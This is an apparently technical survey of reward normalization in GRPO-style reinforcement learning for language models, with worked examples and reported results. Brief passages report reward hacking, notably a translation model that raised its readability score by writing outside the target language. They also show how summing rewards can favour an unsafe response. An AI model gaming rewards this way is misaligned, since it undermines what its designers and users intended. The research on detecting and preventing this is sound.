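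High reward variance does not guarantee a useful signal. When the researchers made movement in FrozenLake more random, filtering stopped helping at 80% randomness and above, because luck alone then made the rewards vary.

### Rewards that depend on the group

In all the examples so far, a response's reward depends only on that response, but some newer rewards also depend on the rest of the group. For instance, a designer who wants varied answers can add a bonus for differing from the other responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that with such rewards, subtracting the group mean changes the target even without dividing by the standard deviation. Most of the paper's analysis and experiments leave out the division.

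Suppose two responses have qualities 1 and 0.5, and each earns a bonus of 1 if they differ from each other. When they differ, their rewards are 2 and 1.5, the mean is 1.75, and the advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. The advantages would be the same without the bonus, because both responses earn it and subtracting the mean removes it. GRPO with groups of two therefore trains for quality alone.

In a larger group, an unusual response earns a bonus and also raises the others' bonuses, because each now differs from one more response. This raises the group's mean reward, which lowers the unusual response's advantage. The usual proof that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient fails here, because the other responses' rewards depend on the response being judged. In effect, GRPO rewards each response for beating the others in its group.

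For a bonus based on comparing pairs of responses, the size of this effect has a simple formula. Raising the group's average reward requires counting a response's effect on its own bonus and its total effect on the others' bonuses equally, for a combined weight of 2. GRPO counts the effect on the others with a weight of −1/(K − 1), where K is the group size. The bonus therefore has only

(1 − 1/(K − 1)) / 2 = (K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

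of its intended weight. That is zero for groups of two, a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight. It never reaches one half.

Gao and colleagues proposed Team-GRPO, which gives each response credit in proportion to how much it changes the group's average reward. To test their theory, they had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model choose among four options by writing a single letter, so they could read the probability of each option directly. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response also earned a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that chose a different option. The table compares the predicted probability of the best option with its probability after 500 training steps.

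| Method | Group size | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GRPO without division | 4 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| GRPO without division | 8 | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| GRPO with division | 4 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| GRPO with division | 8 | 0.713 | 0.717 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 0.537 | 0.541 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 0.537 | 0.532 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 0.537 | 0.538 |

The policy that maximizes the group's average reward chooses the best option 53.7% of the time. Team-GRPO came close to this rate at every group size, while GRPO never did. Training matched the theory very closely, though the task is far simpler than writing full responses.

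The division moved GRPO closer to the best policy with groups of four and eight, but the effect followed no regular pattern across group sizes. With groups of six, the calculated probability is 0.814 with the division and 0.813 without it. Dividing cannot help with groups of two, because the bonus has already canceled out of the difference between the two rewards.

On real survey questions, dividing by the standard deviation made GRPO slightly worse. Gao and colleagues trained the model to answer as a random adult from a given country would, with a reward designed to make its answers match the country's recorded distribution. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.197. With groups of two, the error rose to 0.491 under GRPO without the division and 0.508 with it, as the model gave nearly the same answer every time to almost all questions. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.081. With groups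 of four, the errors were 0.181 for GRPO without the division, 0.207 with it and 0.074 for Team-GRPO.

A larger bonus can sometimes correct the problem. In the four-option test with groups of four, tripling the bonus gave GRPO without the division the same policy as Team-GRPO, as the formula predicts. No bonus is large enough for groups of two. Changing the bonus also does not generally work when the reward multiplies quality by difference instead of adding them. Gao and colleagues tested such a reward on open-ended requests, with groups of two and no division. The untrained model gave an average of 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts. GRPO reduced this to 2.65, and increasing the weight on difference made its training responses more alike.

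## Normalizing over the whole batch, or not at all, 2025 to 2026

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for a handful of responses to one prompt, but each update uses many prompts. A program can instead compute the mean, the standard deviation or both over the whole batch, or skip the division.

Suppose a batch contains two prompts with eight responses each. The model gets the easy prompt right six times and the hard one once. Over all 16 responses, the rewards have a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.50. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward lowers the standard deviation to 0.39.

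| Mean subtracted | Divisor | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Group | 0.58 | −1.73 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Group | Batch | 0.65 | −1.95 | 2.27 | −0.32 |
| Batch | Batch | 1.13 | −0.88 | 1.13 | −0.88 |
| Group | None | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Batch | None | 0.56 | −0.44 | 0.56 | −0.44 |

The gap between a right and a wrong answer determines how much each prompt counts. With the group divisor, the gap is 2.3 for the easy prompt and 3.0 for the hard one. In every other row, both prompts have the same gap. A batch divisor keeps the gaps equal because it multiplies everything in the batch by the same number. Only the group divisor therefore replaces the average success rate with the arcsine target that Bay and Yearick describe.

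The choice of mean mostly affects noise. With a group mean, a rare success on the hard prompt gets 3.5 times as much credit as a routine one on the easy prompt, while a batch mean gives them the same credit. Without a divisor, the average squared advantage is 0.15 with the group mean and 0.25 with the batch mean. If the model solves a prompt in all eight attempts, the group mean makes all eight advantages zero. The batch mean makes them all positive, so the update reinforces whatever wording the model sampled. These effects cancel on average, but they add noise to each update.

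A program with a critic can also use the critic's advantages without normalizing them. If the critic correctly predicts 0.75 for the easy prompt and 0.125 for the hard one, and lambda is 1, the advantages at the first token match those in the row with the group mean and no divisor. The critic's predictions change as the response grows, so different tokens get different advantages.

### The argument for batch-wide statistics

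Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, proposed two critic-free methods. One subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, and works even with a single response per prompt. The other subtracts the group mean and then divides by the batch standard deviation.

They argue that GRPO's advantages are biased because each response's reward affects the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. This effect fades in a batch of 1,024 responses, a typical size for their methods. However, their proof calls an estimate unbiased only if it equals the true advantage on average, and dividing by any constant other than 1 fails that test. The more relevant problem is that an outstanding response raises the standard deviation by which its own advantage is divided. In a group of eight, no normalized advantage can exceed the square root of 7, about 2.65. This limit contradicts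 their warning that advantages explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal, although the division can still give a trivial difference in reward the same weight as a large one.

Their experiments mostly favor batch statistics, by varying amounts:

| Training task | Test | Batch statistics | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Logic puzzles | Average over difficulty levels | 62.1 | 55.7 |
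| Math, Qwen2.5-Math | AIME 2024, eight tries | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Math, Qwen2.5-Math | AMC 2023, eight tries | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| Math, Qwen2.5-Math | MATH-500, one try | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Math with Python, Qwen2.5 7B | Average of five contest sets | 24.1 | 22.6 |

The chat run used one response per prompt for batch statistics and four for GRPO, so matching GRPO's score is a good result for the simpler method. The Python run used the group mean with the batch divisor, but it also used a different estimate of the KL penalty, so the divisor may not explain the whole lead. Most of that lead comes from AIME 2025. The averages on the other four contests differ by only 0.6 points.

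The most striking result comes from training on 30 contest problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on a new set, while normalizing with batch statistics reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, the batch-normalized model solved 40% of the new problems at least once. This is the highest share possible when 2.5% of attempts succeed, so it can have solved few if any of them more than once. GRPO had also fitted the training problems much more closely, and the comparison does not show how it would have done on the new set if training had stopped at 71%.

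Hu, Liu and colleagues recommend rewards of −1 and 1 rather than 0 and 1 for the method with the batch mean. Normalization alone would give the same advantages for both scales. The choice probably matters because this method subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, so doubling the spread of the scores halves the effective beta.

### Near-ties in larger experiments

Mistral compared three versions of GRPO for *Magistral*, its first reasoning model. All three subtracted the group's mean reward. One then divided by the group's standard deviation, another divided by the minibatch's, and the third did not divide. Each minibatch was a whole batch in these tests. Mistral saw no significant difference in evaluation scores or in how fast responses grew longer, and chose the minibatch version.

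Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the same comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. Each batch held 768 responses, 16 for each of 48 prompts. To separate a method's speed from its final level, they fitted the success rate R at compute C with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

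The three versions again performed similarly. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch divisor, which they called "marginally better". They later reverted each choice in their finished recipe, including this one, one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these changes barely moved the ceiling and mainly affected speed. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02. In an earlier test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. *REINFORCE++* cites the study as confirmation that batch statistics are better at scale, but a marginal difference is weak support for that claim.

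Both projects also removed many of the prompts on which the group divisor has the most influence. Mistral cut its math problems from 501,000 to 38,000 by discarding those that a model never solved or solved too easily, and it dropped groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. Khatri and colleagues' final recipe permanently removed a problem once its success rate reached 90%. Less filtering might have produced a larger difference, but neither project tested this.

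### One response per prompt

Batch means are most useful when a program samples only one response per prompt, because there is then no group to average. Sampling one response suits agents that use tools, since some of their attempts take much longer than others and a group isn't complete until its slowest attempt finishes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, trained models with one response per prompt, subtracting the batch mean and not dividing.

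One experiment compared batch and group means on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 math problems. For each update, the batch-mean version used one response to each of 128 prompts, and the group-mean version used four responses to each of 32 prompts. Both subtracted the mean without dividing the result, and everything else was the same. Over about 4,000 updates and 30 evaluations, the batch mean led by an average of 0.43 points on two sets of contest problems. After update 3,000, the group mean led by 0.22 points. Scores typically changed by about 0.8 points from one evaluation to the next, so this is a tie. The extra prompts seem to have made up for the batch mean's noisier baseline.

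Another experiment tested whether centering was necessary. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to solve math problems with a Python tool, again with 128 responses per update. With centering, it averaged 36.2% on three test sets after 700 updates and made 3.3 tool calls per problem. A version that learned only from successes scored 9.8% and had stopped using the tool. Learning only from successes is equivalent to using rewards of 0 and 1 without a baseline, because failures then have an advantage of zero. The experiment shows that training needs to lower the probability of failed responses, but not that a batch mean is better than a group mean for this.

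A batch mean also depends on how the program averages the loss. Suppose a right answer has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one has 3,000, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. If each response counts equally, their total weights are 0.25 and −0.25. If each token counts equally, the weights are 0.125 and −0.375, and the update mostly discourages what the model wrote. In general, the weights under token averaging add up to

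Cov(R, T) / mean(T),

where R is the reward and T is the length. This is negative whenever failures tend to be longer. A group mean should suffer less, provided that responses to the same prompt have similar lengths.

When Hu, Zhang and colleagues switched a running tool-use experiment to averaging the loss over tokens, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens within about 150 updates. The share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%. When each response had equal weight, both figures fell slightly. The instability that earlier reports attributed to batch means may therefore have come from how those experiments averaged the loss, although nobody has rerun them to check.

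### Does the difficulty of the data matter?

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on either 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard math problems, using 128 prompts and 1,024 responses per batch. Removing the divisor from batch normalization made training on the easy problems more stable and more accurate, but made little difference on the hard ones.

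They attributed this to prompts with nearly identical rewards, whose tiny standard deviations magnify the advantages. But the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is at least 0.33, and when all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero. The batch's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall success rate, so it drops below 0.33 once p passes 87.5% and is 0.1 at 99%. If seven responses to a prompt are right and one is wrong, the wrong one has an advantage of −0.88 when only the group mean is subtracted, −2.65 with GRPO, and −8.8 when the difference is divided by the standard deviation of a batch with 99% success. On nearly solved data, dividing by the batch's standard deviation therefore magnifies rare failures more than GRPO does.

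Even so, when the same researchers subtracted the group mean, the batch divisor clearly outperformed the group divisor. They credited it with keeping gradients small, but that can be true only while the success rate is well below the point where the batch divisor becomes smaller than the group divisor. They recommend the group mean with the batch divisor as a general choice, but their results on easy data favor using no divisor once most answers are right.

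The easy and hard sets differed in both average difficulty and how widely difficulty varied. The experiment therefore supports the claim that nearly solved data has an effect, but not that a wide mix of easy and hard prompts does. By the arcsine argument, a wide mix should matter for the group divisor, but none of these studies varied the mix while holding average difficulty fixed.

### Longer training and critics

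A model that trains long enough on a small dataset eventually solves nearly all of it. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a critic for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 math problems, with 1,024 responses per iteration. They compared normalizing the critic's advantages over the batch, as most programs would, with using them raw.

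Both versions reached similar training rewards, but the version with raw advantages did better on the AIME 2025 contest problems, which the model had not trained on. Its advantages stayed small, whereas the range of the normalized ones kept growing. If the model solves 99% of its problems and the critic predicts 0.99 for each response, a right answer has a raw advantage of 0.01 and a wrong one has −0.99. Dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.1, gives 0.1 and −9.9. With normalization, the model keeps making large updates when it has little left to learn from these problems, which could explain the overfitting. Qi and colleagues also object that subtracting the batch mean can reverse the sign of a small positive advantage, as in the earlier control tasks, but they did not test subtracting the mean separately from dividing by the standard deviation.

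On a larger set of 40,300 problems, raw advantages brought only modest gains. Qi and colleagues think this is likely because training had not converged. That is plausible, but the larger run also differed in other ways, such as using a critic that was given the reference answer to each problem. Their tests with 30-billion-parameter models cannot settle the question either, because the versions with raw advantages also kept the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards.

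Results from short runs fit the same explanation. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math for 80 steps. Removing both the group divisor and GRPO's length adjustment raised accuracy from 52.6% to 52.9% with one random seed and 54.4% with the other, a gain no larger than the difference between seeds. But training length cannot explain every tie, because the batch and group means still performed equally well after about 4,000 updates in the experiment by Hu, Zhang and colleagues. That would be expected if the divisor matters late in training and the choice of mean does not.

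The critic might explain why Qi and colleagues benefited from omitting the batch divisor and Mistral did not, but no study here compared normalized and raw advantages both with and without a critic. Liu, Liu and colleagues had no critic and also did better without the divisor on easy data, so the benefit on nearly solved problems does not require one. A critic may still make the division more harmful, because its prediction errors are part of the advantages and the division magnifies them too.

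### Other kinds of reward

The near-ties came from tasks with mostly right-or-wrong rewards. The group divisor can do more harm when rewards are graded, because the differences within a group can then be arbitrarily small.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The score should match how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. The reward combined this match with accuracy, calibration and format. Training subtracted the group mean from the reward but did not divide by the group's standard deviation, which worked better than standard GRPO normalization. That fits the explanation based on graded rewards, but the paper did not repeat the comparison with a right-or-wrong reward.

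Agents that act over many steps pose a similar problem within a single task. In *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared actions that an agent took in the same situation during different attempts. They estimated each action's value partly from what happened after the same action in other attempts. Suppose two actions are worth 0.51 and 0.50 in one situation, and 0.9 and 0.1 in another. The better action has an advantage of 1 in both situations if each has its own divisor, but 0.02 in the first and 1.41 in the second if they share one.

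Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when they applied both divisors to the same recorded attempts at household tasks and online shopping. They sorted the situations into five bins by how much the action values differed. The typical size of the advantages was similar across bins with the group divisor, but rose as the values differed more with the batch divisor. This check did not compare the two divisors in training. Their full method raised success on the household tasks from 90.9% to 95.3%, with 128 attempts per update, but both versions compared used the batch divisor. For the shopping task, they set the divisor to 1.

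Forecasting is the clearest example of how a group divisor can change the goal. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained language models to state the probability of future events, using rewards, such as minus the squared error, whose average is highest when the stated probability is correct. Suppose 80% of one kind of question resolve as yes, and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 80%. Raising the forecast improves the reward at a rate of 0.4 when the answer is yes, and lowering it improves the reward at a rate of 1.6 when the answer is no. Yes answers are four times as common, so the two effects cancel and the forecast stays at 80%.

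Each group contains forecasts for one question, and therefore one outcome. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the pulls from yes and no outcomes equally strong, so the forecast climbs toward 100% when yes is more common. *AlphaBet* proves that the division shifts the target unless the standard deviation is the same for every outcome, and it therefore subtracts only the group mean. The proof covers only the scoring reward, so it does not guarantee that the finished agent is well calibrated. A divisor shared by the whole batch would preserve the balance because it scales both pulls equally.

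The division can also have little effect when rewards depend on the rest of the group. In a wider set of tests, Gao and colleagues found that the group divisor changed GRPO's results by at most 9 points and never closed a gap between GRPO and Team-GRPO.

These results make the type of reward a plausible reason for the disagreement, especially over the group divisor. This explanation of the published scores is still a conjecture, because no study compared the same divisors on one model with both right-or-wrong and graded rewards.

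### Step size as a rival explanation

Changing the divisor also changes the size of the updates. A batch divisor of 0.5 doubles the advantages, and one of 0.1 multiplies them by ten. Adam cancels a constant factor but adjusts slowly when the factor drifts. Liu, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 throughout, and Qi and colleagues used the same rate for the policy. A version that did worse at this rate might have done as well as the others at a different one. This happened with simulated robots, where normalization made little difference once each version used its own best settings.

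This matters most for the benefit of raw advantages late in training. If normalization does harm only by keeping updates large after the model has solved nearly all its problems, lowering the learning rate as the success rate rises should help about as much as removing the divisor. A lower learning rate would not correct the group divisor's effect on forecasts, because that divisor changes the balance between outcomes at any learning rate.

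## Normalizing several rewards trained together, 2025 to 2026

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correctness, the required format, brevity and safety. The training program combines these into a single advantage for each response, and the order in which it adds and normalizes them affects how much each reward counts. GRPO normally adds the rewards and then normalizes the total within the group. The alternative is to normalize each reward within the group and then add the results.

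Suppose a model writes four responses to a dangerous request and four to a harmless one. Helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10, safety scores run from 0 to 1, and both have a weight of 1.

| Request | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2 | 1 | −1.43 | −0.76 |
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | −0.39 | 0.13 |
| Dangerous | 6 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
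| Dangerous | 8 | 0 | 1.17 | −0.39 |
| Harmless | 2 | 0.99 | −1.34 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 4 | 0.98 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Harmless | 6 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Harmless | 8 | 0.97 | 1.34 | −0.07 |

For the dangerous request, adding the rewards before normalizing gives the only unsafe response the highest advantage, because helpfulness varies far more than safety. Normalizing first corrects this. For the harmless request, the safety scores differ by at most 0.02, but normalizing first makes those differences count as much as the ones in helpfulness. The most helpful response then gets a slightly negative advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends normalizing first and suggests giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness. With those weights, the least helpful response to the harmless request would have the highest advantage, 1.49.

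If the small differences in safety are noise, that update is a mistake. GRPO's divisor can cause the same mistake with a single graded reward, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the divisor improved results when such a reward was noisy. Normalizing the rewards first applies such a divisor to each of them.

### What the weights multiply

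Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out what happens to the designer's weights when the program adds first. If reward i has weight wᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the weighted total has standard deviation σ, the advantage is

Σ (wᵢσᵢ/σ) × zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the standardized reward. Each weight is in effect multiplied by the spread of its own reward. Weights still work, but the designer has to know the spreads to choose them. A safety weight of 3 would change the totals for the dangerous request to 5, 7, 9 and 8, which puts a safe response on top. The divisor σ is the same for every reward, so removing it does not change the balance between rewards within a group.

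In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) expressed the same effect as a correlation. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1. If the program adds them before normalizing, their correlations with the advantage are 0.98 and 0.20. If it normalizes each reward before adding, both correlations are 0.71.

Adding first does keep one exchange rate for all prompts, since a point of safety is always worth a point of helpfulness. Normalizing first sets a new rate for each prompt, based on a handful of responses. (Multi-task Pop-Art also gave each Atari game its own divisor, but from long-running statistics.)

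Adding rewards before normalizing them causes a further problem when the main reward does not vary within a group. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) gives a secondary reward a weight of 0.1. If all responses in a group give the same answer, only the secondary reward differs, and GRPO cancels its weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Half the responses might then have advantages of 1 and the other half −1. Normalizing each reward before adding would preserve the weight and give advantages of 0.1 and −0.1. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same effect in groups where no response earns the main reward. If one response in eight earns the secondary reward, its advantage is 2.65, however small the weight.

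### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, made the best-known case for normalizing first. In their example, a response can meet two criteria, each worth 1 point, and a group has two responses. The table shows the advantage of the better response; the other has the same value with a minus sign. (The paper's values are 0.71 times the normalized ones here, because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

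| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the divisor | Normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the example, a response that meets both criteria gets no larger an advantage under GRPO than a response that meets one. Normalizing each reward before adding them doubles the advantage for meeting both, but so does removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The example is therefore a stronger argument against that division than for normalizing each reward separately.

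The two remedies differ in larger groups. Liu, Dong and colleagues counted how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produced the most. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalizing them discards the difference between responses with equal totals, while normalizing each reward first generally preserves it. One exception is an example from Liu, Dong and colleagues, in which three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two standardized rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero, although they state that GDPO gives these responses nonzero advantages.

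Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is correct but badly formatted, six are wrong but well formatted, and one is neither. GRPO gives the first seven the same advantage, 0.38. Normalizing each reward before adding them gives 0.91 to the correct response, 0.20 to the well-formatted ones and −2.11 to the last. This gives a larger advantage to responses that meet the rarer criterion, which is correctness here. If good formatting were rarer, a wrong answer in the right format would get a larger advantage than a correct one in the wrong format.

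After adding the normalized rewards, GDPO subtracts the batch mean from the sum and divides by the batch standard deviation. Without this step, the advantages would grow with the number of rewards (by a factor of √n for n uncorrelated rewards), and some runs without it failed to converge. The step does not change the relative weights of the rewards.

### The 0% format score

The first test trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a public benchmark.

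| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the divisor | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format.

Because the average is 0%, every run without the divisor must have ended at 0%, below the untrained model. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that removing the divisor can make training unstable, but failure in every run suggests a systematic cause, probably the different reward scales. Suppose four responses are equally correct and two of them have the right format. GRPO gives those two an advantage of 1 and the others −1, as large as in a group where correctness varies by several points. Without the divisor, the advantages are only 0.5 and −0.5, while differences in correctness can produce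 advantages of 3 and −3. Correctness could then far outweigh the format reward across the batch.

Rescaling the correctness reward to run from 0 to 1 would test this explanation, but the paper does not report that experiment. The result still suggests that removing the divisor is not always safe. Removing it often made little difference when training used a single right-or-wrong reward, but the divisor may compensate for mismatched scales when there are several.

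### Mathematics and code

In the mathematics experiments, a correct answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens each earned 1 point. Across three models and five test sets, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten and less accurate in four. The largest accuracy advantage was on AIME contest problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided the drop in accuracy that occurred with GRPO.

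Changing the reward raised accuracy slightly more than changing the normalization. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.2% on AIME with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO. Halving the length reward's weight barely changed how many responses were too long. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy to 53.3% with GRPO and 57.7% with GDPO, but more responses were too long (29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO).

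On four coding test sets, GDPO's pass rates were 1 to 3 points higher than GRPO's when training used two rewards. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long. GDPO also normalizes advantages across the batch, which GRPO does not, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of normalizing each reward before summing them.

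Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports that a similar method failed. Four versions of a search agent normalized five rewards separately, and none beat training on a summed reward in which the rewards for good search behavior depended on a correct answer. Verma blames correlations between the rewards. The evidence is weak, since one run ran out of memory and two have no recorded scores.

### Is a fixed scale enough?

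MO-GRPO normalizes each reward within the group and adds the results, as GDPO does, but omits GDPO's batch step. Ichihara and colleagues published it four months before GDPO. They trained models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to raise its readability score by not writing in the target language. On the Chinese task, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese under GRPO, 70.7% under GRPO without its divisor, and 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

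Much of this advantage disappeared once the readability reward penalized text in the wrong language. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, GRPO's translations then beat the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, and MO-GRPO's beat them 74.0% of the time. Ichihara and colleagues also tried standardizing each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation computed from older translation data. This prevented the reward hacking too, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They concluded that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, although fixed statistics can fit badly when the type of text changes.

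Rewards with equal influence can also cancel each other out. When one reward favored long answers and another favored answers close to a reference answer's length, MO-GRPO barely changed a Qwen model's scores. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter equally, but acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong for goals such as safety and style.

### Do the designer's weights take effect?

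Girgis and colleagues tested this with a model that plans a car's path in a driving simulator. The model had separate rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and general driving quality. The "informed" weights put 0.8 on staying on the drivable area, the model's main weakness. In the last row, the program raised a reward's weight whenever the model fell short of that reward's target. The scores are for real traffic scenes and have a maximum of 1.

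| Weights | Adding first | Normalizing first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Informed | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Adjusted during training | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Better weights raised the score by 0.133 when the program normalized the rewards before adding them, but by only 0.018 when it added them first. This is the most direct evidence that normalizing first makes weights easier to use. Normalizing first did not make fixed weights good enough, because the model had scored 0.651 before this training.

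Results were similar on grade-school math problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 76.8% of them, using an average of 127 tokens. With reward weights that adjusted during training, also applied after normalizing, it solved 88.7% using an average of 257 tokens. Training with GDPO had shortened the answers but left more of them wrong.

### Helpfulness and safety

Two groups outside the GDPO team have measured how normalization affects the balance between helpfulness and safety. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*GD²PO*, 2026) trained two models using separate reward models for usefulness and harmlessness. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (*ORPG*, 2026) trained a third model, with three runs per method. The table averages the scores over three sets of prompts.

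| Model | Useful, GRPO | Useful, GDPO | Harmless, GRPO | Harmless, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.17 | 5.22 | 6.34 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.87 | 5.06 | 5.98 | 6.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.11 | 5.17 | 6.41 | 6.44 |

GDPO made the Llama model slightly more useful but less harmless on all three sets of prompts. Both scores rose for the Qwen models, though Qwen3's gain in harmlessness is within the variation between runs. Normalizing first should favor whichever score varies less, but neither paper reports the spreads needed to check that. In both papers, the scores also come from the same reward models used in training, so they may not reflect what people would find helpful or safe.

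Their other tests had mixed results for GDPO. On tool calling with rewards for correctness and length, *GD²PO* found that GDPO was 0.6 points less accurate than GRPO on one model, 0.3 points more accurate on a second and 1.6 points less accurate on a third. When a format reward was added, GDPO was more accurate on all three, by 7.6, 0.1 and 3.8 points. On mathematics, Fang and colleagues used the same two rewards as Liu, Dong and colleagues, but GDPO was less accurate than GRPO (59.4% versus 60.7%), and its responses were 11% shorter.

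### Later rivals

GD²PO starts from GDPO's separately normalized rewards but discards responses that do well on one reward and badly on another, because the two advantages partly cancel. In tool-calling training with two rewards, its strict form raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over GDPO. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes the rewards first, but then concentrates each reward's advantage on the tokens that reward concerns, so a formatting error has less effect on the reasoning around it.

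*CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the divisor to account for correlations between rewards. When added to GDPO's batch step, this adjustment multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it can change the size of the update but not the balance between rewards.

ORPG computes a separate gradient for each reward and reduces the influence of the larger gradient when the two broadly agree. On Qwen3 4B, it scored 5.59 for usefulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, well above GDPO. A simpler version that added the two gradients scored 5.19 and 6.70, also ahead of GDPO. This version calibrated both reward models once on held-out prompts, subtracted each group's mean and used one divisor for both rewards. It did well without giving each reward its own divisor for every prompt, but the scaling may not explain its lead over GDPO because it also applied PPO's ratio clipping to each reward separately.
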